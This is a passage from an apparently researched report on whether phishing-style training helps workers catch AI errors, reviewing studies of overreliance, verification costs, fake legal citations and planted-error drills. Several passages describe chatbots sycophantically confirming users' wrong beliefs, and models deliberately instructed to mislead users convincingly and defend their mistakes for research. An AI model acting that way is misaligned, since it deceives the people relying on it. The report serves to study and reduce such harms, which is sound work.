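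Finally, some staff should take a delayed test without having taken any others since the course. Testing the same people every month could keep them alert and make the course's effect seem to last longer than it would without the tests. In one experiment on *Bad News*, players remained more suspicious after 13 weeks, but they had taken several tests in the meantime. In another, the only earlier test came straight after the game, and the extra suspicion had gone after nine weeks.

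## What a worker must do to catch an AI error, and how that differs from phishing

Hit rates measure only whether workers catch errors. A worker who misses one may never have doubted the answer, or she may have doubted it but been too busy to check. Blanchard and colleagues' review separates *skepticism* (recognising that a response may be wrong or need checking), *verification*, and *reliance* (letting the response affect a decision). It also distinguishes attempting a check from succeeding in it, which makes four steps. Phishing training mostly works on skepticism.

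### From doubt to decision

Suppose a purchasing assistant at the medical centre asks a chatbot to summarise a 40-page contract with a supplier of surgical gloves. The contract renews for another year unless the centre gives 90 days' notice. The summary lists the notice period as 30 days but is otherwise correct.

Blanchard and colleagues describe two reasons she might doubt it. Something in the response may look wrong, perhaps because it conflicts with what she already knows. Or she may know that this type of content, such as a number or a policy term, is especially error-prone or important. Thirty days is an ordinary notice period, so only the second reason could lead her to doubt it.

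| Step | What the assistant does | What training modelled on phishing simulations could change |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Wonders whether 30 days is right | Probably something, mainly by reminding her that errors happen |
| Attempt a check | Opens the contract | Little, since people can refuse an email without looking anything up |
| Succeed in the check | Finds the right clause, and any amendment to it | Almost nothing |
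| Change the decision | Corrects the date in the calendar | Perhaps a little, if she expects consequences for a mistake |

Failing at any step usually lets the error through. Imagine 100 assistants with the same summary. If 40 doubt the date, half of those open the contract, 80% of those find the right clause and 95% of those act on it, about 15 correct the calendar. Training that raised the number of doubters from 40 to 50 would raise the number of corrections to 19. Even that is generous, because it assumes the new doubters are as likely to follow through as the old ones. (An office rule to look up every date would bypass the need for doubt altogether.)

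A worker can also check an output in the wrong way. Many people would ask the chatbot whether it was sure, which only compares its output with more of its output. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 77 people recruited from two universities worked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make mistakes and defend them. In one task, participants had 15 minutes to summarise a 700-word science article, and the chatbot's version contained 11 altered details. One was that sneezing flushes out "cells" rather than "particulates", the word in the article.

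People who kept fewer errors tended to read the task material before turning to the chatbot, and to edit what they pasted. In a separate quiz, some of those who relied on the chatbot most hesitated at first and asked follow-up questions but still adopted its wrong answer, so doubt alone is not enough. That pattern comes from only nine people, and the study can't show that reading first caused the better results, since careful people may both read first and keep fewer errors.

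### Errors with nothing odd about them

Phishing emails often contain visible signs of fraud, but nothing about the words "30 days" distinguishes a right notice period from a wrong one.

If the NIST Phish Scale applied to AI output, most of the errors that matter would rate as hard to detect. The contract summary has no cues that it contains an error, and it fits the assistant's work perfectly because she asked for it.

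Experience may mislead people into thinking that AI errors usually look bad, because they can only remember the errors they caught. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used chatbots, 82% knew that chatbots make things up, 68% had noticed it happening, and 14% weren't sure whether they had ever encountered it. More than half of those who had noticed it said that poor content quality gave the error away.

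This is a difference of degree, because some phishing emails have no visible flaws and some AI errors plainly contradict the previous sentence. Still, AI errors have far fewer visible signs that a lesson could teach staff to look for.

### What a check costs, and what it takes to do one

Rejecting a suspicious email takes seconds, and a genuine sender will usually write again. But a worker who rejects an AI summary of a 40-page contract still has to read the contract. Suppose that takes an hour and reading the summary takes five minutes. Checking the whole summary against the contract would use up all the time saved, and the worker would have to read the whole contract to find out what the summary left out.

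Looking up one clause is different. A three-minute check saves 24 minutes on average if there is a 2% chance that the date is wrong and a missed deadline would mean 20 hours of work. For a summary whose errors would waste ten minutes of a colleague's time, the same check saves an average of 12 seconds and isn't worth doing. One of Ryser's participants already worked roughly this way: "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Advice to verify everything doesn't account for these differences, and busy staff will probably ignore it.

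Some checks also need knowledge that the worker lacks. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sets out what catches each kind of AI mistake in legal work:

- Anyone can find out whether a cited case exists by looking it up.
- To see whether a real case supports the argument, somebody has to read it carefully.
- A case that a later court has overturned shows up in a *citator*, a database that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions.
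- Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice an argument that gives away too much.

The notice period is like the first of these, since the assistant can find it in the contract. But if the summary describes the liability clause as standard, she would need to know what a standard one looks like, and a course about chatbots won't teach her that. Email users rarely have this problem, because they can ring the supposed sender, who knows whether the message was genuine.

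### A tool that is usually right

A worker who recognises a phishing email wants no further contact with the sender. A worker who catches a chatbot's mistake will probably use the chatbot again soon, and her employer wants her to. Phishing training can therefore teach distrust as a general policy, while AI training has to teach workers when to distrust a tool that is helpful most of the time.

How often that is depends on the model. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge. But a model that knows a lot may still guess when it could decline to answer, and Artificial Analysis scores that separately. If two models each knew the answers to 65 out of 100 questions, and one guessed wrongly on 60% of the remaining 35 while the other did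 so on 4%, the first would give 21 wrong answers and the second would give one or two.

Error rates can also change with each release. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a significant fall in hallucinations when that earlier model came out in September. Staff who learn how reliable their chatbot is may need to learn it again a few months later. Published scores are not always a good guide, because the tests change too. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models then scored lower without getting worse, as its *All evaluations* explains. Comparing scores from before and after that change is the same mistake as comparing failure rates for two different phishing lures.

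A worker who disagrees with a strong model may be the one who is wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether examples of praise for a student followed published guidelines. The AI system advising them was right 80% of the time. Both groups were right about 70% of the time without advice and slightly more often with it, but neither reached the 80% they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI.

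The tutors more often overrode correct advice, and the non-tutors more often followed wrong advice. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without explanation, 76% of the non-tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 54% on such items when they had no advice. More scepticism would have helped them on those items but made them less accurate on the ones the AI got right, which were four times as common. Written or highlighted explanations made people spend much longer on each decision without making them significantly more accurate.

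Even leading specialists can be wrong when they disagree with a model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that experts had solved. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The other four systems solved between 21 and 46, so the same expert objection would deserve more weight against some models than others.

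Suppose a payroll clerk flags half of a chatbot's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. If 5% of the answers are wrong, about one in five of her flags is correct. If 1% are wrong, about one in twenty is correct. Her doubt is therefore a reason to look something up, but a poor reason to overrule the chatbot. If she has the contract, she can settle the matter by checking it. If there is no document or other independent source to check, her disagreement may be only weak evidence of an error.

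### More output than people can read

AI can also produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

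Humans reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention and gave the extra changes only what remained.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, perhaps because automated review had grown from 19% of changes to 84%. But many kinds of defect don't lead to a reversal, and professional developers are better equipped to check code than most office workers are to check a contract. The pattern may also be less general than it looks. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage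 points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

Training can't help staff catch errors in output that nobody reads, so the volume of output limits what any training can do. A purchasing department that goes from ten contract summaries a week to fifty would need to decide which ones to check.

### Where a small improvement is worth more

Most of these differences make AI errors harder to catch than phishing emails. One of them makes training more worthwhile. If a single click lets an attacker in, an employer gains little from reducing ten clicks to eight. Suppose 100 employees receive the same phishing email and each independently has a chance *p* of clicking. The chance that nobody clicks is

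(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

At a click rate of 10%, the chance of escaping a breach is about 0.003%. If training cuts the click rate to 8.3%, the same 1.7-point improvement as at UC San Diego Health, that chance rises more than sixfold, to about 0.02%, but a breach is still almost certain.

The result depends on every click causing a breach. If other defences stop 99 clicks in every 100, the same training lowers the chance of a breach from 9.5% to 8.0%, nearly in proportion to the fall in clicks, so small improvements matter least when those defences are weak.

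The harm from one AI error usually doesn't depend on whether other errors are caught. If 100 assistants each have a different contract summary with a wrong deadline, and the number who miss the error falls from 10 to 8.3, the centre avoids 1.7 missed deadlines on average, even though the other errors still get through. Reducing the number of missed errors by a sixth therefore removes about a sixth of the damage. This wouldn't hold if one error could ruin the organisation. The calculation also changes if everyone uses the same faulty summary, because one person who catches the error can then protect the rest by telling them.

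### Lawyers who did not look up their cases

Difficulty and cost don't seem to be the main obstacles to catching AI errors, because people also miss errors that are easy to check. For example, a lawyer can find out in moments whether a cited case exists by looking it up on CourtListener, a free website. Yet Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which somebody relied on material that AI had made up, and by 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves, who may not have known that AI invents cases, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

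We can't tell from the count how often lawyers skip the check. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only cases where a court decision dealt with the problem, and nobody has counted the lawyers who looked up their citations and removed the fakes. Charlotin thinks the count is small, all things considered.

Lack of awareness seems a poor explanation for the lawyers. The first famous case, in 2023, got worldwide attention, and the software developer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate" other professionals. Willison (2025) later called that assumption naive. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes a June 2026 case in which lawyers whose brief had cited fake cases filed a corrected version that contained more of them. Somebody still failed to check, even though the lawyers knew about the errors in the first brief.

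Science has a similar problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 references to works that don't exist, and that journals and preprint sites catch only a fraction of them.

The number of new legal cases is now falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools. If he is right, fewer fake citations reach the courts mainly because the software produces fewer, not because lawyers have become much better at checking.

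### Which phishing findings should carry over

The findings about busy people should carry over best to AI errors, because they don't depend on what the person is looking at. Courses will probably improve what staff know about these errors more than what they do about them, and the lawyers fit that pattern. Alertness will fade after a course. A reminder during the task may matter even more than it does for phishing, because a wrong AI answer contains so little to arouse doubt. The type of error should make more difference to the catch rate than the training does, as the choice of lure did in the phishing trials. False security is also likely to carry over, and could be worse with a tool the employer has chosen and recommended.

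Phishing lessons on spotting visible signs probably won't help workers catch AI errors. General suspicion will probably also be harder to act on, because avoiding a doubtful link takes almost no effort, while avoiding a doubtful contract summary means reading the contract. Workers need to know which facts in a summary are worth looking up and where to find them, and phishing trials provide almost no evidence on how well people learn that.

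The hospital's reduction of about a tenth is therefore only a rough starting point for estimating how much similar training would reduce AI errors that staff miss. The extra steps between doubt and decision should make the effect smaller, but staff who have never had any training may gain more. The phishing trials can't show which difference matters more.

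## Trials that taught people to check AI output

The phishing trials predict that a course on AI errors will help a little and that much of the benefit will fade within months. Researchers have tested a few such courses directly. Most were general lessons on how chatbots work and why they go wrong, while others taught people where one system tends to fail. Some of the effects were large, but nearly all of these studies tested people within days of the lesson, and several had no untrained group for comparison.

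### Doctors with twenty hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write a *prompt* (the request a user types) and how to evaluate the answer. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written descriptions. They could use ordinary medical references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

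The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to see ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged and the other half to see them with planted errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registered plan, doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025, in *Trust or Verify?*).

Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for doctors given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given sound advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those given flawed advice did so in 76.1%.

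These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's cases had none. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by 23 to 28 points. On the same assumption, doctors still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some of them may never have seen the bad advice, because only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

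The trial shows that doctors with 20 hours of AI training still follow bad advice, but it can't show whether the training helped, because all 44 doctors had taken it. To measure the effect, the researchers would have had to give the same flawed advice to doctors who hadn't taken the course. If the errors had lowered those doctors' scores by 25 points, the course would have prevented almost half of the damage, but it would have prevented none if their scores had fallen by 14 points, as the trained doctors' did.

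An earlier trial in Pakistan has the same limitation, because it gave every doctor AI education and varied their access to a language model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with access scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for doctors with conventional resources only. The paper concludes that doctors need AI education, but the trial didn't test whether the education helped. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, so they probably rejected or overlooked some of its good advice.

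Twenty hours is far more training than most employers would give a payroll clerk, and doctors can compare a recommendation with their own medical knowledge. The course also left room for improvement. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, on-screen cues about how far to trust each recommendation raised trained doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

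### A workshop for school students

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 students at a French middle school who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. Most were between 13 and 15. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be incomplete or wrong. Students at the workshop then worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, try it, judge the result and revise the prompt if necessary.

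Two days later, both groups spent up to 90 minutes on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Nobody told the students this. A workplace equivalent would be asking how much notice a contract requires without saying which contract.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
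| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Students' odds of accepting an incomplete prompt were about half as high after the workshop (odds ratio 0.47), and the difference in follow-up questions was larger. As a rough estimate from combining the two results, students neither changed an incomplete prompt nor questioned the answer about 48% of the time without the workshop and 21% with it.

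Students also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct after a complete prompt, as they should have been. This difference was larger in the workshop group, where the odds ratio between the two kinds of prompt was 2.52 times as large. However, this comparison includes only prompts that students had accepted, and the workshop changed which ones they accepted, so the two groups may not have been judging comparable answers.

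Clerc and colleagues also calculated sensitivity (*d′*), which measures how well students told complete prompts from incomplete ones. Sensitivity was 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.150). They suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act when they noticed a problem. That would be encouraging, because phishing training offers little practice in following up a doubt.

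The study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Timetables decided which classes attended the workshop, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and the researchers excluded 19 who did not finish all six problems. The researchers also analysed students as if they had been assigned individually, although whole classes were assigned together. Students in a class share teachers and habits, so the *p*-values make the results look more certain than they are.

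The workshop did not teach students to check facts against outside sources, and the study did not measure whether they did. Learning to notice an incomplete prompt is useful for getting better answers, but a student may still accept a wrong answer to a good prompt. The payroll clerk faces the same problem when a summary contains the wrong deadline.

### Better questions and fewer errors

Training workers in how to ask questions could still reduce the number of errors that reach them. Chatbots are prone to *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with what the user believes even when it is wrong. If the clerk writes "the deadline is 30 June, isn't it?" and the date is wrong, the chatbot may confirm it.

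Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied longer conversations between people and an AI system. When the system repeated users' mistakes in its responses, both its advice and the users' final performance got worse. A lesson in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice, because the system copied users' wrong rankings less directly, but users' errors still spread through the conversation. The researchers conclude that such training may not be enough to make AI advice independent of what the user already thinks.

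A clerk who learns to ask "what is the deadline?" without suggesting an answer may therefore receive fewer errors. Her employer would see fewer wrong deadlines in letters and might credit her with better checking, although she was no better at recognising mistakes. To separate better prompting from better checking, a trial would have to give trained and untrained staff identical outputs as well as letting them write their own prompts.

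### A short text that increased suspicion

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a small randomised trial in Estonia that gave everyone the same AI outputs. The trial asked 36 students in their last year of school to solve eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong for half of the puzzles. Students could adopt the solution or reject it and choose from other answers.

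Before the puzzles, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it sensibly. The text included screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 students read only a short general introduction.

| | Full text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong solutions | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Rejected right solutions | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*), from the group averages | 0.37 | 0.73 |

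The small improvement on wrong solutions was not statistically significant, but the increase in right solutions rejected was. The students seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Their sensitivity looks lower after the full text, but 36 people are far too few to show that the text harmed their judgement. The trial could also have missed a useful benefit, because the 95% interval for overreliance runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13.

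If an office chatbot gave 1,000 answers and 50 were wrong, the same changes would mean that staff catch about four more errors and reject 168 more right answers. Puppart and Aru suggest that lessons should also describe what the system does well. They doubt that general dislike of AI explains their result, because it should also have reduced acceptance of wrong solutions. However, acceptance of wrong solutions did fall slightly, so the results do not rule out that explanation.

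Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones. Perhaps they were working out the answer themselves and sometimes got it wrong. Advice to slow down might therefore also lead people to reject more right answers when they have only their own reasoning to rely on, but have less of this effect when they can look the answer up.

Puppart and Aru excluded five students who read the text in less than 30 seconds. That makes sense when testing the effect of reading the text, but an employer has to include people who skip the lesson, as staff at UC San Diego Health often did.

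Two earlier trials had better results, according to Puppart and Aru. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short text about an AI system's weaker performance on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text on AI literacy made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Puppart and Aru suspect that people may trust a well-known chatbot differently from the simulated systems in earlier research. The texts also differed, and the Estonian trial was too small to contradict the others.

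Longer courses can greatly increase people's confidence, which is easier to measure than their ability to catch errors. Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, surveyed students before and after a 13-week course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. Their confidence in detecting invented AI output rose by 1.45 standard deviations, but the survey did not test whether they detected more of it. In the French study, students' opinions of AI and their self-rated familiarity with it barely correlated with their final scores (*r* = 0.01).

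### Consultants who learned to write prompts

In an experiment first published in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a brief overview of how to write prompts.

Some of the consultants did creative product work that suited GPT-4. Others analysed a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond its ability. To reach the right conclusion, they had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI got the business problem right, compared with 70.6% of those who had AI but no prompting overview and 60.0% of those who had both.

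GPT-4 clearly made people less accurate on this task. The further drop of 10.6 points after the overview is less certain. If the researchers divided the consultants evenly between the two tasks and three conditions, each group had about 126 people, and the 95% interval for that drop is about 22 points worse to 1 point better. The result raises the possibility that training can backfire, but it is only weak evidence that the overview reduced accuracy.

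The overview also had a different purpose from a course on catching errors, because it taught people to get more out of GPT-4. On a task chosen so that GPT-4 would fail, using it more would lead to more wrong answers. Overconfidence could have added to the problem, but greater use alone could explain the result. On the creative work, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, with much better quality. A course that taught general distrust could have reduced those gains.

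The paper appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to D3, a research institute at Harvard. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a problem designed to make it fail might not make a current model fail. Later studies have not settled whether training makes people rely on AI too much. The Estonian students became more willing to reject ChatGPT's solutions, and the French students questioned the chatbot more often. Those lessons discussed AI's mistakes at length, which may explain why their results differed from those of a prompting lesson.

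### Teaching people where a system fails

General training still leaves a worker to decide which of the many facts in a document to check. A purchasing assistant would find it more useful to know that her chatbot often gets notice periods wrong. Blanchard and colleagues consider such specific information more promising than general warnings. They cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues that gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three subject areas, these descriptions helped people check for errors better and rely on the system when they should.

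Someone has to find those weaknesses first and repeat the work whenever the system changes. Mozannar and colleagues tried to automate this work in 2023. Their method grouped similar questions on which people and the AI differed in accuracy. A language model described each group, then refined the description by comparing it with similar questions outside the group. People studied the results before working with the AI, a form of training researchers call *onboarding*.

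The lessons made people more accurate when they classified pictures with help from an image-recognition system, but did not help when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined each stage of the process to find out why.

#### Are there patterns worth teaching?

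If a chatbot's errors were scattered over hundreds of topics, nobody could remember enough rules to avoid them. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 payroll questions and gets 100 wrong. If 70 of the questions are about holiday pay for part-time staff and it gets 30 of those wrong, that pattern's coverage is 30% and its error ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. A clerk could use a warning about that pattern. The pattern "questions with numbers in them" might cover 70 of the errors but also 630 right answers. Its coverage is 70%, but its error ratio is only 0.11, and a clerk who followed a warning about it would check 700 of the 1,000 answers.

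Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of its answers wrong. They looked for patterns in two collections of test questions that people had already sorted by subject or skill. On 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five weak skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. On the exam questions that Mozannar and colleagues had used, it had an error ratio above 0.5 in every maths subject and in two health subjects. A lack of patterns therefore doesn't explain why the earlier lessons failed.

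The more capable GPT-4o had only one weak skill on the maths problems, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still get no warning of about eight in nine mistakes. The error-ratio threshold of 0.5 is also too high for a good office chatbot. A model that gets one contract date in twenty wrong has a ratio of about 0.05 on dates, but checking them may be well worth the time if a mistake is expensive. Stringham and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on the use.

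#### Can software find them?

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the weak subjects and skills they had already identified. A language model scored each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its scores agreed closely with a human judge's. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important and could mislead people.

The method from Mozannar and colleagues never averaged more than 3.25. Its basic form scored 2.4 on the maths subjects from the exam questions and 2.7 on the health subjects. A simpler method, in which GPT-4o described what all the wrong answers had in common, often did better. It scored about 4.5 on the same maths subjects and 3.5 on the health subjects, but its scores varied between models and fell below 3 for one of them.

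Poor descriptions could explain why the original lessons didn't help. An employer may be able to avoid the problem by having staff record the chatbot's mistakes and asking someone who knows the work to group them. But the record would contain only the mistakes staff noticed.

#### Does knowing them help?

The earlier study measured the effect of its lessons by how accurately people answered questions with AI assistance. Stringham and colleagues argue that this measure can miss what people have learned. Someone may know that GPT-3.5 is weak at a subject and still accept its answer because she can't answer the question herself.

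They therefore asked people to predict when the AI would fail. Twenty participants decided whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants predicted the AI's failures better the second time (*d* = 0.88, a large effect). Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points among people without graduate-level training in computer science and by 11 points among those with it.

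After the lessons, participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied some descriptions too widely, to questions that didn't clearly fit. This resembles the worry that staff will learn one cue too narrowly, because in both cases people misjudge where a cue applies.

The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice. Accuracy also rose from zero to 63% on questions that matched none of the failure patterns in the lesson. People may have learned to trust the AI when no warning applied, or they may just have answered differently on the second attempt. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because the online workers in a pilot often misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons.

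People seemed to learn from the descriptions even though they came from the method that had scored poorly at finding patterns. This suggests that the earlier result was disappointing at least partly because of what the researchers measured. The lessons may still not reduce errors at work, where a doubt helps only if someone follows it up. But unlike the people in the earlier study, a purchasing assistant who knows that notice periods are a weak point can look the answer up instead of having to know it already.

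### Which trials are missing

The table shows whether each study can measure the effect of training and how long after the lesson it tested people's handling of AI output.

| Study | People taught | Untrained comparison group | Random assignment to training | Test of handling AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Doctors | No | No | After the course, at an unstated interval |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consultants | Yes | Yes | Same experiment |
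| Puppart and Aru | School students | Yes, with a short introduction | Yes | Same session |
| Clerc and colleagues | School students | Yes | No | Two days later |
| Stringham and colleagues | Mostly doctoral students and friends | No | No | Same session |
| Gogovi | University students | No | No | None, only self-ratings |

Three of the six trials had an untrained comparison group, and two of those assigned people to training at random. The only randomised comparison among workers tested a prompting lesson on highly educated consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The longest stated delay between training and testing is two days. None of the six compared a course with a simple reminder that AI makes mistakes, so even a clear benefit would not show whether it came from the lesson or from simply being reminded.

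A larger trial in China may fill part of the gap. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a registered experiment with 480 students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges. The experiment randomly assigned six classes to have access to AI and learn a five-step decision-making procedure called TRACE, six to have only AI, six to learn only TRACE, and six to have neither. Students had four weekly 45-minute sessions, with less help from the procedure each time.

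After help with the procedure ended, the students who had trained with AI all received the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some were right, and others contained a factual error, ignored a constraint or lacked necessary information. The test was demanding because, to succeed on an item, students had to respond to the advice appropriately, reach a suitable judgement and explain it.

Students also took a later test without AI, which can show whether they remembered how to make a decision but not whether they still caught AI errors. Xiong registered the trial only after it had finished and has not posted results in the registry. In the group without the procedure, 103 of 120 students completed the AI advice test, compared with 114 in the group with it. If the students who dropped out were weaker than average, the procedure will look less effective than it was.

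*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot lecture and chatbot exercise for second-year medical students and notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is also limited.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned ordinary office workers to take a course on AI errors or no course, then measured weeks or months later how well they handled both right and wrong outputs. Phishing training trials have included thousands of working staff, while the comparable evidence for AI comes from small groups, students and specialist professionals.

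### Small and short-lived?

Some of the immediate effects are much larger than one would expect from the phishing trials. The French workshop was associated with an odds ratio of 0.47 for accepting an incomplete prompt, whereas embedded phishing training at UC San Diego Health had an odds ratio of 0.905 for failing a simulation. But the hospital measured what staff did during ordinary work, while the French students knew they had to evaluate answers and were given a form for doing so. Early phishing research on volunteers, such as the PhishGuru trial, is a closer comparison. In that trial, the gap between trained and untrained people after four weeks was roughly twelve times the hospital's average.

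If AI training follows the same course as phishing training, its effects will shrink when researchers test it on busy staff. This is only a forecast. AI lessons may have more to teach than phishing lessons, since the French students practised following up a poor answer and the lessons on failure patterns taught people which answers to doubt.

A small Estonian study gives some direct support to the prediction that general training will mostly make people more suspicious. Lessons on specific AI weaknesses seem more likely to improve judgement, because they give people a reason to treat one answer differently from another, but there is still little evidence for this. A fair trial would compare a lesson on specific weaknesses with a general course of the same length, and count both the errors people miss and the correct answers they reject.

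The prediction that the benefit will fade is almost entirely untested. Two days is too short to tell, since people who attended the German surveying office's phishing tutorial still had about half of their gain after four months. Lessons about a chatbot's weaknesses can also go out of date, even if staff remember them. A clerk who learned an older model's weaknesses could keep checking answers that no longer need it and miss a new kind of mistake. A delayed test would therefore need to give some people the original model's outputs and others the current model's, to distinguish forgotten lessons from outdated ones.

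## Practising on planted AI errors

After a one-day course on AI errors, the payroll clerk has to remember what she learned. Phishing simulations give staff practice during ordinary work, and an employer could do the same with AI output. Suppose the clerk asks the office chatbot to summarise the new vacation policy, and software changes the deadline from 30 June to 30 July before the summary reaches her. This is a *planted error*, a mistake deliberately put into AI output to train or test the person checking it. If she flags the date, a message tells her she caught a planted error. If she tries to send the summary instead, the software holds it back and shows her the right date and where to find it in the policy.

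*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises of this kind and compares them to phishing simulations. It explains how to run one but does not test it. Most of the evidence comes from airports, which have been inserting fake weapons into X-ray images for more than twenty years.

### Running the exercise

The planted errors should resemble mistakes that the office's own AI makes. Staff can report the real mistakes they notice, and someone can find others by checking a random sample of outputs line by line against their sources. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts, used errors that would also suit a payroll office, such as a figure from an earlier period, a year-to-date total or two transposed digits.

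Some planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. Seven errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information. People may not have the same weaknesses as AI reviewers, but a clerk reading a summary that leaves out an exception also has nothing odd to notice.

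A language model can write the planted errors. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, and it wrongly answered a medical question it usually got right. Errors written this way may be more persuasive than ones a model makes unprompted, so someone who knows the work should review them before use.

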